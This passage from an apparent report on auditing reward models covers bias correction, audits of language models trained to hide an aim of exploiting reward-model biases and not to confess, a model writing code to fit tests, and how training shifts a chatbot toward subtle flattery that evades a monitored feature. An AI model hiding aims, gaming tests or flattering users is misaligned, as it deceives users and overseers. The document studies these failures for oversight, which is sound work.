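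This method covers every one-word answer, so it can find problems that nobody thought to look for. However, people seldom want one-word answers, and reward models learn mostly from longer ones. The human comparison is also imperfect, because the website showed people pictures and asked only which item they ranked higher. An overseer who finds a strange score should test whether the same problem appears in full answers.

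### Correcting the reward model

When an overseer has found an unwanted quality, the developer can try to remove it from the reward head. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, trained an autoencoder in which particular features had to track named qualities, such as length or confidence. They used natural differences between answers as well as rewrites that changed one quality. For each quality, they then calculated a direction C in the embedding space and subtracted part of it from the reward head w:

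w′ = w − λ × (w·C)/(C·C) × C

If w is (2, 1) and the length direction is (1, 0), setting λ = 1 gives a new head of (0, 1), which ignores length and keeps the other weight unchanged. But if the direction is (1, 1), because longer answers in the data were also more accurate, the new head is (0.5, −0.5), which still rewards length a little and now penalises accuracy. A direction that mixes in other qualities can therefore make a reward model worse, so Liu and colleagues limited each edit by how much it reduced the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons.

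On three tests of bias, combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The largest gain came on pairs selected because style and people's choices conflicted, where almost any reduction in the weight on style should help. A more informative experiment used one edited reward model to train two chatbots. Both were rated less verbose and less sycophantic by a separate language model, and the quality of their answers stayed about the same. In this case, the edits carried over to the chatbots trained with the reward model, which Nadaf had left as an open question for edits to a reward head.

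*RewardExplainer* (2026) starts with less information. It used 50 pairs scored by a reward model to derive six specific ways an answer might gain an undeserved score, after using altered answers to filter out explanations that didn't hold up. Training on data that targeted these mechanisms made three reward models more robust on two bias tests.

### Has the trained model learned a hidden aim?

A chatbot could learn to pursue whatever its reward model scores highly and hide that it does so. To create such a case, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a language model to exploit known biases in reward models, then trained it not to reveal this aim. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of biases as 52. Teams that didn't know the model's aim had to discover it.

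*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams uncovered the model's hidden aim. The teams could use behavioural tests, interpretability tools and analysis of the training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. The audit therefore shows that people can uncover a hidden aim under favourable conditions, but not that they could have done so by interpreting the model's internal features alone.

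Sheshadri and colleagues compared the tools more systematically. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and then trained them all further not to confess. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator could use only ordinary conversation, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs.

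The most useful tools worked without access to the model's internals. One used a second language model to generate many varied passages, which the target continued as plain text instead of as a chat. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of target. Steering the target towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%, partly because it often produced false confessions.

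Sparse features did help with one model, which had a hidden scepticism about AI regulation. The investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with them and 1 of 16 without. Features about AI governance and criticism of government prompted the investigator to ask about specific laws. But with each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs. In another case, the features clearly pointed to the format of programming problems, but the investigator still failed to work out that the model was writing code to fit the tests. A more capable investigator might make better use of such clues.

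These results don't transfer directly to aims learned from a reward, because Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behaviour by training on example conversations or documents describing it. Such narrow training may leave clearer traces than ordinary reward training.

Kocher and colleagues compared each of the models with the 52 biases to the model it was trained from. They ran both models on the same ordinary text and recorded, at each point, which possible next word pieces were more likely in the biased model. The word pieces that repeatedly ranked near the top related to about a third of the biases. This gives an auditor a useful start, though recognising a relevant word when one already knows the bias is easier than working out the bias from the word.

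They also applied a non-negative factorization to these changes to separate the effects of training on different subjects. For a model trained on false facts about baking and computer code, one factor contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained programming words and a stray "Cake". A third contained mostly fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

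None of these audits started from named axes of the reward model itself. Named axes would give auditors a list of qualities to check, so they wouldn't have to search for an unknown aim. For example, if they knew that a reward model favoured admissions of error, they could check directly whether the chatbot gave in to users who were wrong. The list would help only if the axes' names had passed the causation test. Otherwise, the auditors could spend their time on qualities that the reward model doesn't reward.

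### Can personalisation be limited to harmless qualities?

A chatbot that adapts to each user could learn to repeat that user's political opinions as easily as it learns to write shorter answers. Movva and colleagues propose letting only selected features vary between people. If S is the set of permitted features, the part of a user's score that depends on features is

(sum over features in S of β_user × z) + (sum over all other features of β_shared × z)

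Suppose most people prefer lists, so the shared weight on writing in paragraphs is −0.4. One user's choices might change that weight to +0.2. The weights on political content would stay the same, even if that user always chose answers from one political side.

Movva and colleagues chose formatting partly because it seemed low-risk. The second most divisive feature, whether a drafted text came as prose or as an outline, was also about style. They found that learning from a few examples was more efficient when people saw pairs that differed strongly in the chosen feature than when they saw random pairs. The gain in accuracy was small, and they accept that black-box methods might achieve larger gains, but such methods wouldn't show which preferences they had personalised.

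This kind of restriction requires axes that mean the same thing after each refit, so it relies on stability as well as prediction. With unnamed reward directions, a developer could freeze the third weight, but after a change of axes that weight would cover a different mixture of qualities. The restriction also relies on specificity, which is part of the causation test. If answers in paragraphs tended to take firmer political positions, someone with a higher weight on paragraphs would also see more of those positions.

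An overseer could check for this by comparing the political content of the selected answers before and after personalisation, and by checking whether the permitted weights differ between political groups. Movva and colleagues identified preferences that vary with people's country, gender and politics, so a developer could exclude a style feature that turned out to indicate political affiliation.

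### What the checks would miss

An overseer who finds nothing alarming among the named axes may have looked at only a small part of the model. Movva and colleagues' features achieved only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing on HH-RLHF. The other 70% could come partly from a preference that the overseer would want to know about.

The compared answers may also never have differed in a quality that matters, such as secular versus traditional values, an example from Movva and colleagues. The reward model will still score secular and traditional answers differently, and the difference may come from its base language model. Developers can reduce this problem by checking which qualities vary between the answers before paying anyone to judge them. Other facts, such as where the neutral point lies in Community Notes, can't be inferred from the choices at all.

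An axis's name may also be wrong for unfamiliar text. In the 2024 study, all the successful rewrites were under 100 tokens and none involved multi-turn conversation. One reader suggested that the model might judge realistic answers more sensibly. If so, the rewrites would show only that it handles unusual text badly. That weakness would still matter in training, because a chatbot generates many answers and shifts towards those that score highly, including answers unlike any that people compared.

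This pressure also affects the axes that overseers monitor. Suppose a reward model gives one extra point for flattery, and a feature detects open compliments but not subtler flattery, such as "as an expert, you'll already know this". If the developer subtracts the feature from the reward, open compliments no longer get the extra point, but subtle flattery still does. Training then shifts the chatbot from open compliments to subtle flattery, so the monitored feature falls to zero while the chatbot flatters people as much as before. It's therefore useful to keep at least one measure of flattery out of training and use it only for checking.

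Nadaf's software includes a measure intended to predict which qualities are at risk. It estimates how well a set of tests covers each quality, on the theory that training will exploit the poorly covered ones. He proposes leaving one quality out of the tests, training a chatbot, and seeing whether that quality deteriorates, but he hasn't run the experiment.

Finally, many overseers can't inspect the inside of the reward model. Nadaf points out that no tool of this kind works on leading AI companies' private reward models unless the companies provide access. Outsiders can still study the finished chatbot's behaviour, and results from Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this is currently the more productive approach. Barez and colleagues consider it unclear whether methods for looking inside models can yet find the failures that behavioural tests miss.

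### A worked checklist for one axis

Suppose someone claims that feature 212 in a reward model means "admits error when the user objects" and that the model rewards it. An overseer worries that chatbots trained with this reward model will give in to users who are wrong. The checks below use invented results.

1. Refit the autoencoder from new random starts and on each half of the comparisons. In each refit, look for the feature whose values on the same 1,000 answers best match those of feature 212. The correlations are 0.93 for the new starts and 0.88 for the halves, so there is a stable feature to name. A best match of 0.3 would end the check here.

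2. Give the name, but not the feature's values, to judges who haven't seen the feature before. Have them mark 300 new answers from the whole range of values, not just the top. Their judgements correlate at 0.62 with the feature. Names produced in the same way for random directions reach only 0.12.

3. Try simpler names. Word count has a correlation of 0.25 with the feature, but "apologises" reaches 0.58, almost as high as the claimed name. Compare answers that apologise without backing down with answers that back down without apologising. The feature averages 0.4 on the first group and 2.1 on the second, which favours the original name.

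4. Repeat the second step on other kinds of text. The correlation remains high in another language but falls to 0.2 in conversations about code. The name should therefore apply only to ordinary chat.

5. Rewrite the answers. Take 200 conversations in which the user wrongly objects to a correct answer, and write two replies of equal length for each, one that stands by the answer and one that gives in. Giving in raises the score by 0.9 on average, when the typical gap between two answers is 3. Adding a polite sentence that concedes nothing raises the score by only 0.2, so politeness can't explain most of the effect.

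6. Set feature 212 to zero and score the same replies again. Reading off its contribution to the score isn't enough, because contributions failed to predict effects in Nadaf's experiments. The advantage of giving in falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Switching off equally active random features leaves it at 0.9. The feature therefore carries a little over half of the effect, and other parts of the model carry the rest.

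7. Measure how much of the score the feature accounts for. Across all comparisons, it explains 4% of the variation in the gaps between scores. Where the user has objected, it explains 21%. The overall figure would have made the problem look unimportant.

8. Train one chatbot with the original reward model and another with the feature removed. Have people who know nothing about the feature count how often each chatbot gives in to a mistaken user. The first does so in 41% of conversations and the second in 24%. Removing the feature helps, but the developer still has to find what else rewards giving in.
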